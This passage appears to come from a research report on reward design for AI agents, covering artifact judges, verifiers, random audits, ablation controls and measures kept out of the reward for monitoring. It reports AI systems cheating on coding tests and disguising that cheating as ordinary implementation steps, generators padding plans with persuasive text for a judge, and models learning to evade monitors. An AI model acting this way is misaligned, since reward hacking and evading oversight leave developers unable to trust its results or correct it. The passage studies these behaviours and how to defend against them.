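A judge that reads the artifact can catch faults visible in the text, such as vague plans and instructions to announce compliance. It may miss cheating, since Gemma sometimes described its cheating methods as ordinary implementation steps. Reading the resulting program gives a judge more evidence. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, asking coders to review their own programs reduced cheating for every coder, though most still cheated on some problems. Separate verifiers blocked most cheating programs, but those that let almost none through also rejected some honest solutions.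 Telling verifiers that a program had passed the standard test made most of them accept more cheating, so a judge of artifacts should probably not see the outcome.

To discourage irrelevant crops, Hou and colleagues have a judge decide whether the crop contains useful evidence, and they base part of the agent's reward on that decision. The judge sees only the question and the crop, not the agent's reasoning or code. Their trained agent used relevant crops much more often than DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner did, without losing accuracy. An agent can't easily add persuasive text to a crop from a photograph, but a generator can add it to a plan or skill because it writes everything the judge reads.

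### Random audits and unrewarded measures

Occasionally withholding an artifact reveals needless calls, empty announcements, copied plans and pointless detours, because performance stays the same without them. The random crops revealed this kind of problem in DeepEyes. Jia and colleagues' deletion tests on memory notes show that such tests can also improve a reward.

Audits work best for judging a generator as a whole, and a single audit gives almost no information about a single piece of advice. In a training run with 32,000 calls to the executor, like the one described earlier, withholding the advice in a random 5% of calls would give 1,600 runs without advice to compare with 30,400 runs with it. If the success rates were 60% without advice and 70% with it, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect a generator whose advice does nothing.

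The choice of replacement can affect the result. When Wang and colleagues gave Mini-o3 random crops, its accuracy on V\* fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. But the model often rejected the crops and kept requesting new ones, reaching its tool-call limit in 84.8% of rollouts. When the researchers made it answer at that point, accuracy was still well below normal, but part of the original drop came from this disruption.

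Removing the artifact entirely can overstate its value in another way. Wang and colleagues measured how far the model's probability for the correct answer exceeded its probability for the most likely wrong one. In DeepEyes, this lead grew by 0.41 on average after a call with the real crop and by 0.36 after the same call with a random crop. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from making the call. The neutral-text control suggested earlier would reveal a similar effect with plans.

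Finally, a developer can keep one good measure out of the reward and use it only for monitoring. This helps most when the reward stands in for the outcome, as a judge's score or a match with target advice does. Koyluoglu chose the final version of each advisor by running the executor with its advice on validation questions, not by agreement with the targets. Kim and colleagues' second set of questions served a similar purpose, since the tool bonus lowered results there but raised them slightly on the main benchmark.

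Wong and colleagues found that monitors suppressed cheating more when they had a stronger influence on training, but models also learned to evade them more often. Leaving a measure out of the reward avoids training the model to evade it, but also means the measure doesn't directly correct the model. If the developer repeatedly changes the reward or picks the version that scores best on this measure, some of the pressure to evade it returns, so the final evaluation needs tasks and checks that weren't used to make those choices.
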